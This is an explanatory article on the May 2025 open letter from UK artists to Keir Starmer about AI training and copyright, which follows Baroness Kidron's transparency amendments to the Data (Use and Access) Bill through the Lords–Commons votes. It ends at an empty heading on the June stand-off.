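# The May 2025 open letter from UK artists to Keir Starmer on AI and copyright

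## The dispute over AI training before the letter

On 10 May 2025 more than 400 British musicians, writers, artists, executives and organisations published an open letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on artificial intelligence and copyright. They wanted the government to accept an amendment by Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, that would have made AI companies tell copyright owners which works they had used. The dispute behind the letter involved both a government consultation on changing copyright law and a separate data bill, to which peers had added their own copyright clauses.

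### Copyright and the training of AI models

Copyright protects books, songs, pictures, films, broadcasts and news articles, among other works. The owner decides who may copy the work, distribute it or put it online, and can sell that permission, which is called licensing. Copyright covers how an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas, so a second journalist may report the same events in different words.

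Training an AI model means having it learn patterns from very large collections of text, images, sound or video. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the copying at each stage. A developer first downloads a dataset, which puts a copy of every work in it on the developer's machines. Software then cleans the files, breaks text into small units represented as numbers or compresses images, and may make further temporary copies in the process. During training, the model attempts a task such as predicting the next word of a sentence, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) according to the result.

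Google and the Publishers Association disagreed about whether a trained model still holds copies of the works used to train it. Google told the officials that its kind of model stores "learned relationships" between pieces of text, while the association pointed to a model that had reproduced passages of a Harry Potter novel word for word. Whichever is right, downloading a work to train a model in Britain makes a copy, which needs permission unless an exception covers it.

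In 2025 UK copyright law had one exception written for computer analysis, the text and data mining exception in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. It lets people copy protected works for such analysis without the owner's permission if they have lawful access to the work, acknowledge the source where practicable, and do the analysis solely for non-commercial research. It does not cover a company training a commercial product. Anyone who passes the copy on or uses it for another purpose without the owner's agreement infringes copyright. Some developers also relied on a separate exception for temporary copies, which has its own conditions.

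The copyright law that applies to AI training depends on where the copying happens. Large AI firms told officials that they trained their main models abroad, usually in the United States, where companies defend unlicensed training as "fair use", a doctrine that judges apply case by case. British copyright owners might therefore have no claim under British law, even if it prohibited unlicensed training. Getty Images, a picture agency, was suing Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in the High Court over this issue. The judgment, which came after the letter, did not solve the owners' problem. The court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of a work, and the court had no evidence that Stability's model did. That ruling was still under appeal in March 2026.

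Developers also disclosed little about their sources, so creators often could not tell whether anyone had trained AI on their work, let alone prove it. Much of the later argument in Parliament was about this problem and a proposed remedy, a transparency duty that would legally require AI companies to disclose which protected works they used and how they obtained them.

### The consultation and the opt-out

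In 2022, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Conservative government planned to extend the research exception to text and data mining for any purpose. It dropped the plan after rights holders objected, and talks between the two industries on a voluntary code then broke down. The Labour government elected in July 2024 opened the later consultation on 17 December of that year. Some accounts wrongly attribute this consultation to the Conservatives, possibly because the 2022 plan was theirs.

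The UK government's consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described the law as disputed and said that ministers would not wait for the courts to settle it. Ministers wanted copyright owners to control their work and be paid for it, AI developers to have easy and lawful access to material, and both to have more transparency. The paper set out four options.

| Option | Rule for training | Ministers' view |
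|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | Prolongs the uncertainty for both sides |
| 1 | Require a licence in all cases, even from firms that train abroad and sell in the UK | Gives owners more control, but makes Britain less competitive and could keep some of the best models out |
| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose without permission, with few or no restrictions | Helps developers, but leaves owners without control or payment |
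| 3 | Allow data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, with supporting measures on transparency | Preferred |

Option 3 became known as the opt-out. Ministers argued that leading developers avoided training in Britain because its rules were unclear, and that small British firms that could not train overseas were left at a disadvantage. They also argued that copyright owners gained nothing from rights that did not apply to training elsewhere. With an opt-out, they said, developers could train in Britain on ordinary web material without legal risk, while owners with something valuable to sell would reserve their rights and negotiate. Their example was a news publisher that routinely reserves the rights to everything it publishes and then licenses it to AI firms. The European Union already had a similar exception. Ministers said they would not introduce the exception without measures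 to make developers transparent and to let owners reserve their rights easily.

That condition was hard to meet, because ministers themselves said the tools for reserving rights were not good enough. The most widely used is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. Over half of news publishers already used it to block the main AI crawlers. But it applies to a whole site, not to individual works, and it does not let an owner accept search engines while refusing AI training. A reservation attached to one copy of a photograph does not cover copies posted elsewhere. The right to make a reservation also often belongs to a publisher or other company rather than to the author or performer.

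The UK government also conceded that nobody knew how far the European rule had led to more licensing. This weakened the case more than the technical faults did, because the opt-out offered creators licensing income in exchange for a looser rule.

Creative organisations objected to both the principle and the mechanics of a broad exception. In responses that the UK government later summarised, they argued that it would let AI systems learn from their work without payment and then compete with them, and that opting out would be impractical. Several pointed out that image libraries, publishers and record labels were already licensing works under existing law. The Society of Authors added that the consultation itself was creating uncertainty and so harming the market it was meant to encourage.

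The underlying disagreement was about whether an author's silence should count as permission. Under existing law, an author who has never heard of AI training has not agreed to it, and a commercial developer who copies the work in Britain needs a licence. The opt-out would have treated that author's silence as permission. A large publisher with a legal department could manage under either rule, but this would be harder for an illustrator whose pictures are scattered over other people's websites. The consultation paper had no settled answer for that case.

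Some respondents from the AI and research sectors also objected to the opt-out. They thought it was stricter than the rules in competing countries and therefore unlikely to bring AI training to Britain. If they were right, creators would have lost their default protection while Britain gained little AI training in return.

The government's consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online form and 1,410 by email. Most respondents rejected the opt-out. Most responses came from the creative side, and many repeated or built on template answers that campaigners had circulated, so the total shows how well organised the opposition was but doesn't measure public opinion.

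On the closing day of the government's consultation on AI and copyright, more than 1,000 musicians released a "silent album" in protest, *Is This What We Want?*, made of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. The same day, newspapers across the country ran the Make It Fair campaign on their front pages.

### Kidron's clauses in the data bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill (the data bill) was a separate measure that never contained the opt-out. It dealt with such things as data-sharing schemes, digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables. If the bill had been defeated, ministers could still have proposed the opt-out elsewhere. A minister later told the Commons, in a debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, that the bill had been drafted largely under the previous government and "did not originally refer to the matter of copyright at all".

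Kidron criticised the bill at its first main debate in the Lords, on 19 November 2024, a month before the consultation opened. She asked why the country had "a data Bill that is silent on data scraping", the automated collection of material from websites. Her speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024).

In January 2025 she put forward clauses to fill the gap. Their text, in UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2025), would have required ministers to make regulations with these effects:

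- Operators of crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK would have to comply with UK copyright law wherever the training took place.
- They would have to name their crawlers, the companies behind them, their purposes and the recipients of the data. They would also have to use separate crawlers for search and for AI training, so that an owner could refuse one without disappearing from the other.
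- They would have to disclose the web addresses visited, the material used and how they obtained it, with enough detail to identify individual works, and update this every month.
- The data protection regulator could investigate and fine them, and copyright owners could sue for damages if they failed to disclose.

Drafts of the regulations were due within six months of the bill becoming law. The first duty was the most ambitious because it directly targeted training abroad. The others addressed the problem of proof.

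The Earl of Devon, a copyright litigator, supported the clauses as a way to make licensing more likely. But he told peers that they "would not strictly be necessary" if Parliament let the courts apply the existing law, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

Peers voted for the package by 145 to 126 on 28 January, according to Press Gazette. The vote was formally on a minor part of it, a requirement to assess how well the regulator did its new job. UK Parliament's *Lords 'tidies up' Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) therefore lists a division on the "data commissioner's performance" and none on copyright.

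In March, the government used its large Commons majority to remove the clauses at the committee stage. *UK government ditches AI copyright protection proposals from data bill* (Hersey, 2025) reported that Chris Bryant, the data minister, said he supported many of the Lords' changes in principle but that they did not belong in this bill while the government was working through the consultation. The News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers, had urged the committee to keep the clauses, arguing that they changed nobody's rights and only made existing ones enforceable. That is a fair description of the disclosure clauses, but less so of the clause on training abroad, which would have extended the reach of British law.

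### Concessions before the letter

Ministers then began to make concessions, though not on disclosure. On 30 April the Guardian reported that they had drafted their own amendments, a story Music Business Worldwide picked up in *UK government to offer concessions on controversial AI copyright rules*. The first amendment committed the government to publish, within 12 months of the bill becoming law, an assessment of the economic impact of each of the four options. The assessment had to cover copyright owners and the developers and users of AI, including individuals and the smallest firms (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

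The second promised a report by the same deadline. According to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025), the report had to include proposals on technical tools for controlling access to works, the effect of copyright on developers' access to data, transparency and licensing. Both duties fell on the government and neither required AI companies to disclose anything, so a songwriter would be no better able to find out whether a developer had used her songs.

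A few days later, Courea and Milmo (2025) reported a larger shift, on the opt-out itself, in the Guardian article *Ministers reconsider changes to copyright law after backlash*. According to a source close to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, the opt-out was no longer his preferred option but one of several under consideration. Kyle went less far on the record, telling the paper that the government was "listening to the consultation", a quote that the trade newsletter Complete Music Update (2025) repeated on 6 May.

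The article appeared in the print edition of Monday 5 May, while Complete Music Update dated the report to the weekend before, 3 and 4 May. Either way, it came at least five days before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused the reported change of mind. The consultation responses, the February protests and the Lords vote all came early enough to have contributed. However, an anonymous briefing is not a formal change of policy, and the opt-out was still under consideration when the letter appeared.

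On 7 May the bill reached its last stages in the Commons. Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues* reports that the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins brought back Kidron's proposals. MPs rejected the first of the revived clauses by 287 votes to 88, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Report Stage* (2025). They accepted the government's economic assessment without a vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). TheyWorkForYou also records that Bryant had the bill's formal title amended that day to mention copyright works and the development of AI systems. This change made it harder for ministers to maintain that copyright had no place in the bill.

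The changed text had to go back to the Lords, where the bill had started. A bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same wording, and it passes between them until they do, a stage known as ping-pong. At each turn a House can accept the other's changes, reject them or offer an alternative. Peers were to consider the Commons' version on Monday 12 May, and Kidron had a new transparency clause ready, Amendment 49B. The letter asking Starmer to accept it came out on Saturday 10 May.

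## The letter, its signatories and the amendment it backed

Kidron organised the letter, according to The Guardian's *Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa among artists urging Starmer* (2025). The News Media Association announced it to the press. Trade bodies that had signed the letter reposted the announcement, including the Music Publishers Association in *Creative industry leaders urge the Prime Minister to support UK creativity*.

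Other accounts credit other organisers. The Bookseller's *Industry leaders urge Prime Minister to enforce copyright law* names the association's Make It Fair campaign. Music Business Worldwide's *Elton John, Paul McCartney among artists urging UK government to ‘protect copyright’* and law firm BCLP's briefing *AI and Copyright* (2025) credit the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of publishers, authors, music businesses, unions and photographers. The coalition's own statement of 13 May mentioned the letter but did not claim to have organised it (AOP, *Government Must Accept Lords Transparency Amendment To The Data Bill*, 2025).

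These groups overlapped. The British Copyright Council, for example, belonged to the coalition and also supported Make It Fair. Kidron probably led the effort, and the groups helped with names and publicity. The Guardian was well placed to know this but was not neutral, because its publisher belonged to the coalition, the News Media Association represented it, and two people from the paper signed the letter.

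### The argument in five paragraphs

The full text of the letter is in InPublishing's *The creative industry writes to the Prime Minister*. In the first paragraph, the signatories call copyright the "lifeblood" of the creative industries, because it gives creators moral authority over their work and provides an income for 2.4 million people. They add that scores of British businesses have joined their fight, including some that use and develop AI. They don't name these businesses, and no major AI developer is on the list of signatories.

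In the second paragraph, the signatories deny that they oppose progress. They write that creative people adopt new technology early and that British "creative minds" were behind inventions from the lightbulb to AI. This stretches "creative" from artists to inventors, but ministers had given them a reason to raise the point. Kidron complained to peers on 12 May that Peter Kyle had spoken of people who "resist change", according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

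In the third paragraph, the signatories argue that AI needs creative work "as much as it needs energy and computer skills", so Britain has something valuable to sell. If Britain gives that work away to please "a handful of powerful overseas tech companies", they say, creators will lose future income and the country will lose its standing as a creative power. It will also lose any hope that everyday technology will reflect British values and laws.

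In the fourth paragraph, the signatories ask the government to accept Kidron's amendments, which would "put transparency at the heart of the copyright regime" and "spur a dynamic licensing market". They do not give a clause number, but the clause was 49B. The last paragraph appeals to members of both Houses and ends with "Our work is not yours to give away."

The letter does not explain how disclosure would lead to payment, but Lord Black, a Conservative peer, did so in the Lords debate. He said developers who had to declare whose work they were taking would know that they would "end up in the courts" unless they negotiated a licence. The threat of a lawsuit works if the copyright owner has a good case under British law, which is less likely for models trained abroad. In the BBC's *Elton John and Dua Lipa seek protection from AI*, Julia Willemyns of the Centre for British Progress, a think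 tank, said such proposals would not stop foreign firms from using British content.

### The figure of 2.4 million

The 2.4 million figure is the official number of jobs in the creative industries, which differs from the number of people who earn money from copyright. According to The Creative Industries' *UK creative industries jobs grow to 2.42m* (2024), government statisticians estimated 2,419,000 jobs for 2023, the latest full year available when the letter came out. The culture department, DCMS (2025), later put the 2024 total at 2,409,000. It has since warned that shrinking survey samples make these estimates less reliable.

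The count includes second jobs, so an actor who also works part-time in a museum counts twice. It covers every occupation, including a publisher's accountants and receptionists, and it includes software. *Creative Industries Skills Audits* (2026), from the publicly funded research centre Creative PEC, put IT, software and computer services, excluding video games, at 985,540 jobs in 2024, about 40% of the total. Without those jobs, the count is about 1.4 million.

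Copyright protects computer code too, so there is a case for counting some of these jobs. But the category also includes computer consultancy, and probably some companies that develop AI. The fields that most of the signatories came from are much smaller. In a ministerial answer, Parkinson (2023), in *Arts*, gave these numbers for 2022:

- 283,000 in music, performing and visual arts
- 280,000 in film, TV, radio and photography
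- 209,000 in publishing

Kidron had worded the claim more carefully in the Lords six months earlier, when she said that the creative industries "employed 2.4 million people".

### The press release and the misreporting

The best-known accusations of theft, "mass theft" and "years of copyright theft", come from the press release, not the letter. ACID's *Creative titans and industry leaders urge the Prime Minister* reproduces the press release with the letter as an annex. The signatories wrote of giving work away and never used the word "theft", though the News Media Association had already complained of intellectual property "theft on a mass scale" in its evidence to the Commons committee.

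In the release, the campaign used the phrase "years of copyright theft" to criticise the economic assessment and report that the government had offered. Bloomberg's *Elton John, Dua Lipa Urge UK to Rethink AI Copyright Plans* (2025) attributed the phrase to the letter, while The Bookseller correctly attributed it to the campaign. The distinction matters because calling unlicensed training "theft" implies that it is plainly unlawful, whereas the government described the law as disputed. Many signatories may well have agreed with the campaign, but the letter they signed was milder.

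The release also included a fallback proposal that is not in the letter. Lord Brennan, a Labour peer, said that if ministers could not accept Kidron's amendments, they should bring in provisions that would allow transparency measures "in months, not years".

Some news reports misdescribed the letter's demand. *British government under fire from hundreds of artists* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune, reported that the government wanted to use the data bill to create a copyright exception for AI training and that the letter called for "the plans to be scrapped". The bill contained no such exception, and the letter never mentions the opt-out. The story also reported that the amendment would require authors' permission for the use of their work. Amendment 49B dealt only with disclosure, and any need for permission came from existing copyright law. The BBC described the letter as a call to "update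 copyright laws", although Kidron told peers that her amendment "would not change copyright".

The confusion is understandable, because "give our work away" sounds like a reference to the opt-out, and signatories were attacking that plan in interviews. The music producer Giles Martin told the Guardian that the opt-out could be impractical for young artists. He said Paul McCartney's first thought when he wrote "Yesterday" was how to record it, not how to stop someone stealing it.

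### Who signed

The published list has 406 entries under five headings. Three names appear twice (Sean Glynn, Sam Hecht and Ellie Peers), which leaves 403 different names, so "more than 400" is accurate. The list misspells Coldplay as "Coldpay".

| Heading on the list | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 50 | Paul McCartney, Kate Bush, Dua Lipa |
| Writers, Theatre & Film | 191 | Kazuo Ishiguro, Tom Stoppard, Ian McKellen |
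| Artists & Designers | 44 | Antony Gormley, Rachel Whiteread, David Chipperfield |
| Media | 16 | The chief executives of the Financial Times and Telegraph Media Group |
| Arts Organisations | 105 | The National Theatre, Sony Music Publishing executives, the head of the actors' union Equity |

The last heading is misleading. Only 26 of its 105 entries are theatres, opera and dance companies, orchestras, festivals or arts venues. Most of the others are company executives, trade bodies, unions and organisations that manage copyright. Not all the business people are under that heading. Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music Group, is listed without a title among the singers under Music.

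Many of these signatories stood to gain from licensing. Record companies and music publishers own large catalogues that AI developers might pay to use, and the heads of Warner Music UK and Sony Music UK both signed. Newspaper groups could license their archives and new articles. The Copyright Licensing Agency and NLA Media Access, which sell permissions on behalf of owners, would have had a new market. Mark Getty, co-founder of Getty Images, signed while the company was suing Stability AI.

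Lord Black also had an interest of this kind. The release describes him only as a Conservative peer, but he told the Lords that he was deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, whose chief executive had signed the letter. He predicted that 49B would "turbocharge an embryonic licensing market".

Unions such as Equity and the National Union of Journalists represent people whose work and pay AI could affect. Chief executive David Martin signed on behalf of the Featured Artists Coalition, which represents performers. Performers and record companies both want AI developers to pay, but they can disagree about how to divide the money, which the letter doesn't discuss. Amendment 49B would not have settled this either, because it would have given information only to copyright owners. A singer whose record company owned her recordings could not have used it to ask about them.

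"Our work" in the letter's last line meant different things to different signatories. For a novelist it was usually something she had written, while for a record company it was a catalogue of other people's performances. This difference doesn't make the argument for disclosure wrong.

### What Amendment 49B required

Amendment 49B would have required ministers to make regulations, which are detailed rules made under an Act. It would not have imposed duties on AI companies directly. The amendment's text is in the House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason*.

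The regulations had to cover any business running a service that made an AI model available and had links with the UK. A service had such links if it had a significant number of British users or if the UK was one of its target markets. The regulations also had to cover other businesses that processed the relevant data. They applied wherever the model was trained, so an American company with a popular chatbot in Britain would have had to disclose what it used.

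These companies would have had to publish information about the text and data used at each stage of building and running a model:

- pre-training and training, the main rounds of learning
- fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller set to adapt the model's behaviour
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which a finished model looks up documents while it answers a question
- any other data input

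The inclusion of retrieval was important for newspapers, because a model can draw on today's article without ever having trained on it.

The amendment would have required each company to provide "an effective mechanism" for copyright owners to identify every individual work of theirs that it had used, so a general description of the data would not have been enough. It left ministers to decide what form the mechanism would take, such as a searchable database, and how often companies would have to update the information.

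Companies would also have had to disclose the bots that collected material for them, including bots run by others. For each bot, they would have had to give its name, the legal entity responsible for it and its specific purposes. Website owners could have used this information to decide which bots to block.

Ministers could, but did not have to, make lighter rules for small companies and micro-entities (the smallest category in company law) and different rules for companies registered in the UK.

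The amendment borrowed its enforcement powers, including investigation and financial penalties, from Part 1 of the bill, which dealt with data-sharing schemes. It did not itself set a maximum fine or name a regulator. BCLP wrote that the amendment would give enforcement powers to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, but that description fits Kidron's January clauses better than amendment 49B.

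The amendment would have required ministers to put draft regulations before Parliament within 12 months of the bill becoming law. Both Houses would then have had to approve them, so the duty on companies could have started after the 12-month deadline.

Complete Music Update's *House Of Lords puts transparency obligation for AI companies* (2025) explains that Kidron's new amendment demanded less than the January package. It omitted the clause on training abroad and the owners' right to sue over a failure to disclose, and it gave ministers twice as long to draft the regulations. It kept a way to find individual works, which the letter's signatories needed most.

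### What a novelist could have found out

Suppose a novelist owns the copyright in her books and suspects that an American company used one to train a chatbot popular in Britain. Without 49B, she could read whatever the company had chosen to publish about its data, and she could ask the chatbot about her novel. If it reproduced long passages word for word, that would be strong evidence of copying. If it only summarised the plot, it might have learned that from reviews. If it produced nothing, the company could still have trained on the book, since models don't repeat everything they have learned from.

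If she blocked crawlers on her own website, she still would not know whether the company's dataset included a pirated copy that someone else had posted. In theory she could sue and ask a court to order disclosure, but she would have to start an expensive case on little more than a suspicion. Kidron (2024), in *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* had told peers that owners "have not a clue" when companies scrape their work.

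With regulations under 49B in force, she could have used the company's mechanism to search for her books. If it worked as the amendment required, it would have shown which of them the company had used in the model. She could also have seen the names and purposes of the company's bots and who was responsible for them.

The novelist might still not have learned where the company got the book. Kidron told peers that an owner would "see who took their work, what was taken, when and why", but 49B did not expressly require companies to give the date of copying or the source of each copy. Ministers could have required those details in the regulations, and a later version, 49D, did require companies to disclose how they had accessed works. Knowing the source could matter a lot to the novelist, because a copy from a pirate site would raise different legal questions from one the company had bought.

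If the company had copied her novel in Britain for commercial training without a licence, she would have had evidence for an infringement claim, and the company would have had a reason to negotiate. If all the copying had taken place in the United States, she would have had the same evidence but might have needed to take it to an American court, where the company could have argued fair use.

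## The government's reply and the votes in Parliament

The government replied the same day through a spokesperson quoted by the BBC, who said that ministers wanted both creative industries and AI companies to flourish and would make no changes unless they were "completely satisfied they work for creators". The spokesperson also pointed to the economic assessment and report that ministers had already promised, but did not agree to accept Kidron's amendment, as the letter had requested. Starmer does not appear to have published a reply of his own.

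Peers got a fuller answer on 12 May from Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a junior minister in the business and technology departments. According to Westminster Brief, she told them that creators should license their work and be paid for it, and agreed on the need for "greater transparency" about training. But she would not legislate before officials had worked through the consultation responses. Both sides said they wanted transparency but disagreed about whether this bill should commit the government to a law on it.

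### A month of votes

Labour had 403 of the 650 seats in the Commons but no majority in the Lords, where Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and independent crossbenchers could together outvote it. Kidron could therefore keep winning votes in the Lords while ministers kept winning in the Commons.

| Date (2025) | House | Text voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Lords | Amendment 49B | Passed, 272–125 |
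| 14 May | Commons | 49B | Rejected, 297–168 |
| 19 May | Lords | 49D, replacing 49B | Passed, 289–118 |
| 22 May | Commons | 49D | Rejected, 195–124 |
| 2 June | Lords | 49F, replacing 49D | Passed, 242–116 |
| 3 June | Commons | 49F | Rejected, 317–185 |
| 4 June | Lords | Kidron's motion to insist on 49F | Passed, 221–116 |
| 10 June | Commons | Second rejection of 49F, with government amendments instead | Passed, 303–189 |
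| 11 June | Lords | The government amendments | Accepted |
| 19 June | – | Royal Assent | Bill became law |

The Lords figures come from the official record, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The figures for the first Commons vote come from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025), and those for the second and third come from other pages on the same site. The count for 10 June comes from TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) and may differ slightly from the official one.

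Conservatives cast 156 of the 272 votes for 49B, but only 83 of the 221 on 4 June. Few Labour peers rebelled. Eighteen voted for 49D, and no more than seven voted for any other version. In the Commons, all 300 Labour MPs who voted on 10 June backed the government, though some of them wanted more than ministers were offering. During the debate on 49D, for example, Polly Billington asked for a backstop power in the bill and then voted to reject the amendment, according to Beyond the Vote.

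### Financial privilege

The Commons rejected 49B and 49D on the ground of financial privilege, its claim to control taxation and public spending. This claim dates from resolutions of 1671 and 1678. When a Lords amendment would cost public money, the Speaker or a deputy, advised by the Commons clerks, announces that it engages the privilege. MPs can still accept the amendment, which waives the privilege. If they reject it, they give the cost as their only reason, and by convention the Lords do not send the same amendment back.

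The Commons' formal reason against 49D, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), was that it "would involve charges on public funds". The Commons gave no further reason, although ministers argued about the merits at length in the debates, and it did not identify the charges. The charges were probably the costs of enforcement, since Jones had told peers that no existing body had the skills and resources for the job and that funding needed proper discussion.

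Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, complained on 14 May that he had never seen the privilege invoked in almost 25 years in the House. He suspected that the aim was to stop the Lords from bringing 49B back. Bryant replied that the government did not decide whether an amendment engaged the privilege. That was correct, but the government had made a political choice when Bryant told MPs that it did not think waiving the privilege was appropriate.

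The tactic, if it was one, forced Kidron to change the text of her amendment but gained ministers little time. Wishart predicted that peers would return with a different amendment, and Kidron did so five days later.

The Commons rejected 49F, calling the proposed statement unnecessary because the government had already promised a report and an economic assessment. MPs also said it was "not appropriate" to require draft legislation within three months of them. The Labour MP Valerie Vaz (2025) wrote on her website that 49F fell because of its cost, but the official reason does not mention cost.

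### From regulations to a draft bill

Kidron asked for less binding action each time she rewrote the clause. She began with 49B, the version the letter had backed. The full texts of 49D and 49F are in UK Parliament's division records for 19 May and 2 June.

| | 49B | 49D | 49F |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ministers had to produce | Draft regulations | Draft regulations | A statement and a draft bill |
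| Deadline | 12 months after the Act | Six months after the government's copyright report | Three months after the report |
| What owners would learn | Each work used, and details of the company's bots | Works used and how the company accessed them | The same as 49D, plus the third parties that supplied the data |
| Enforcement | Required | Allowed | Required in the draft bill |

Amendment 49D dropped the search mechanism and the disclosure of bots. It would instead have required companies to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information", a looser test that left more to the regulations. It would also have let the government finish its report first. The report was then due within 12 months of the Act, so the draft regulations could have come as late as 18 months after the Act.

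Amendment 49F dropped the requirement for regulations. Instead, the technology secretary would have had to give the Commons a view on the scale of copyright infringement by AI companies, its effect on the economy and on individual copyright owners, the disadvantage to British firms whose rivals infringed, and whether existing powers were adequate. On the same day, the government would have had to publish a draft bill on transparency for committees in both Houses to examine.

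On paper, the draft bill required by Amendment 49F was stronger than 49D, because it had to include enforcement and name the suppliers of data. But a draft bill is a proposal published for scrutiny, which ministers need not introduce and Parliament need not pass. Regulations under 49B, once in force, would have given a novelist a legal right to know whether a company had trained on her books, while 49F would have given her only a published plan for such a right.

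### Delay, and settling everything together

Bryant's main objection on 14 May was that amendment 49B would have no immediate effect. He told MPs that it offered something "in six, nine or 12 months' time", while creators were worried about what was happening that day (Westminster Brief). The Conservative shadow minister called it "astounding" that the main criticism of the amendment was its run-in period. The government's alternative at that point was a report after 12 months, with no law attached. The delay was a reason to want a faster measure, but Bryant did not have one. When a backbencher asked for interim measures, he said he did not know what non-legislative ones would look like.

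He also wanted to settle the issues "in the round, rather than piecemeal". He argued that transparency, technical tools, access to data, enforcement and control over a person's voice and likeness were all connected, and that nobody in either House had yet dealt with the copyright status of works made by AI. He planned to bring AI companies and creators together in working parties once Parliament had finished with the bill.

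Several peers had already answered this on 12 May. One crossbencher told the Lords that people needed to know what was in the models, whatever the copyright rules were. A Conservative peer who found parts of 49B too prescriptive voted for it anyway, because transparency would be necessary under either an opt-out or an opt-in. She urged ministers to take a power to make regulations and use it when their policy work was finished. This was a good answer to Bryant, who said the wider package was "worth nothing" without transparency. The details might still depend on the policy; under an opt-out, for instance, a copyright owner would also want to know whether a company had respected a reservation of rights.

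Founders of AI companies made a related complaint in a letter to Kyle on 12 May, saying that the amendment pre-empted the consultation. Jones made the same argument on 4 June, saying that good government "does not assume" what the responses will say. Kidron replied that the "Government did pick a side" when they named a preferred option. That made the government's position inconsistent, but it didn't show that the founders were wrong. The amendment left all four options for training open, but it did settle whether disclosure should be a legal duty, which the government had also consulted on.

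### Enforcement and training abroad

Ministers also criticised the enforcement provisions. Bryant said 49B "basically asks the Secretary of State to draw up" the enforcement, which would normally take a whole bill. Jones said ministers could not hand the task to "the first regulator that comes to mind". She added that transparency would not be "a silver bullet" for small creators, who would still have to take companies to court.

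The drafting of 49B had more substance than Bryant suggested, because it relied on enforcement powers in the data bill, but it left ministers to find a regulator and the money. The two sides held similar views on the cost of going to court. Bryant had "some sympathy" with 49B because an individual artist could not sue as Getty Images had. Kidron argued that transparency had to come first because "what you cannot see you cannot enforce".

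Kyle objected on 22 May that the next version, 49D, lacked enforcement. This was partly right, since 49D allowed the regulations to include enforcement but did not require it. Version 49B had required it, but ministers and the Commons rejected that version because it would cost public money, and Kidron then made enforcement optional. Ministers later rejected 49F, which made enforcement compulsory again.

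Kyle also objected that UK law could not reach training abroad. This was largely true for infringement claims, but the objection was much weaker against disclosure, because all three versions applied to services with UK links, wherever the company had trained the model. Parliament could set conditions for selling a service in Britain without claiming to govern copying abroad. A foreign company might still have refused to comply, and enforcement against a firm with no British office or assets would have been difficult.

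### Whether AI companies could comply, or would leave

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer who had founded two AI companies and written three copyrighted books, raised the most technical objection. He said that Britain has no database of copyright ownership. By his account, a typical training set contains a billion items, and checking their status at one second each would take 31 years and eight months. Even a dataset a hundredth of that size would take about four months. He was the only crossbencher to vote with the government in all four Lords divisions.

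The arithmetic is right for checking items one after another, but computers can process many at a time. Also, 49B required a company to let owners find their own works, which is easier than working out who owns everything in a dataset.

A peer who belonged to the Design and Artists Copyright Society answered with the example of LAION, a public dataset. He said it already documents more than five billion images, and that companies run services that search it for particular owners' works. This shows that search on that scale is possible when a dataset records its sources, but not that every developer has kept such records. Jones raised the more practical difficulty that much online material has no clear metadata (attached information such as the author's name). A photographer whose picture had circulated without her name would probably need an image-matching tool to find it.

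Julia Willemyns of the Centre for British Progress also warned in the BBC's report of 10 May that restrictive copyright rules would drive AI development overseas. Tarassenko cited a JL Partners poll of 500 developers and investors in British AI. Of those polled, 94% said their work relied on models built with publicly available web data, and 66% said projects would move abroad if British data laws were more restrictive than those elsewhere.

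Those answers came from people who stood to gain from looser rules, and the question, as he reported it, was about data laws in general. A disclosure duty gives companies less reason to move than a ban on training does. A developer that left London for San Francisco would still have had to disclose its data if it kept a significant number of British users. It could have avoided the duty by leaving the British market, but that would have hurt British users. The burden on small firms that stayed was a more serious worry, and Jones pointed out that nobody had assessed it. Kidron's amendments let ministers decide whether small companies should have lighter rules.

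Tarassenko also argued that licensing was already growing under existing law, citing the Guardian's agreement with OpenAI. Large publishers could make such deals without 49B, but individual authors were in a weaker position.

### Elton John's interview and Kyle's regret

Elton John, who had signed the letter, spoke to the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg on 18 May, four days after MPs rejected 49B. He called the government "absolute losers" and said he felt "incredibly betrayed". He said that letting AI companies use artists' work without payment would be theft, and that young musicians did not have the money to fight large technology firms. He was mainly attacking the opt-out, which was not in the bill.

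Peers voted the next day, and Kidron's majority rose from 147 to 171. The number of crossbenchers voting with her rose from 39 to 67, while the number of Conservatives fell. The interview may have helped, but peers were also reacting to the Commons' use of financial privilege and voting on a more moderate text.

Kyle took a softer tone when he asked MPs to reject 49D on 22 May, saying he regretted having named a preferred option at the start of the consultation. Eight days earlier, when asked whether the opt-out was still preferred, Bryant had said only that ministers were "open-minded" and that he had tried not to use the term "opt-out" at all.

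Kyle also promised working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards, one more than the two Bryant had described. These were concessions on how the government would make its policy, but they did not remove the opt-out from the list of options or give creators a date for a law.

### The stand-off in June and the final terms

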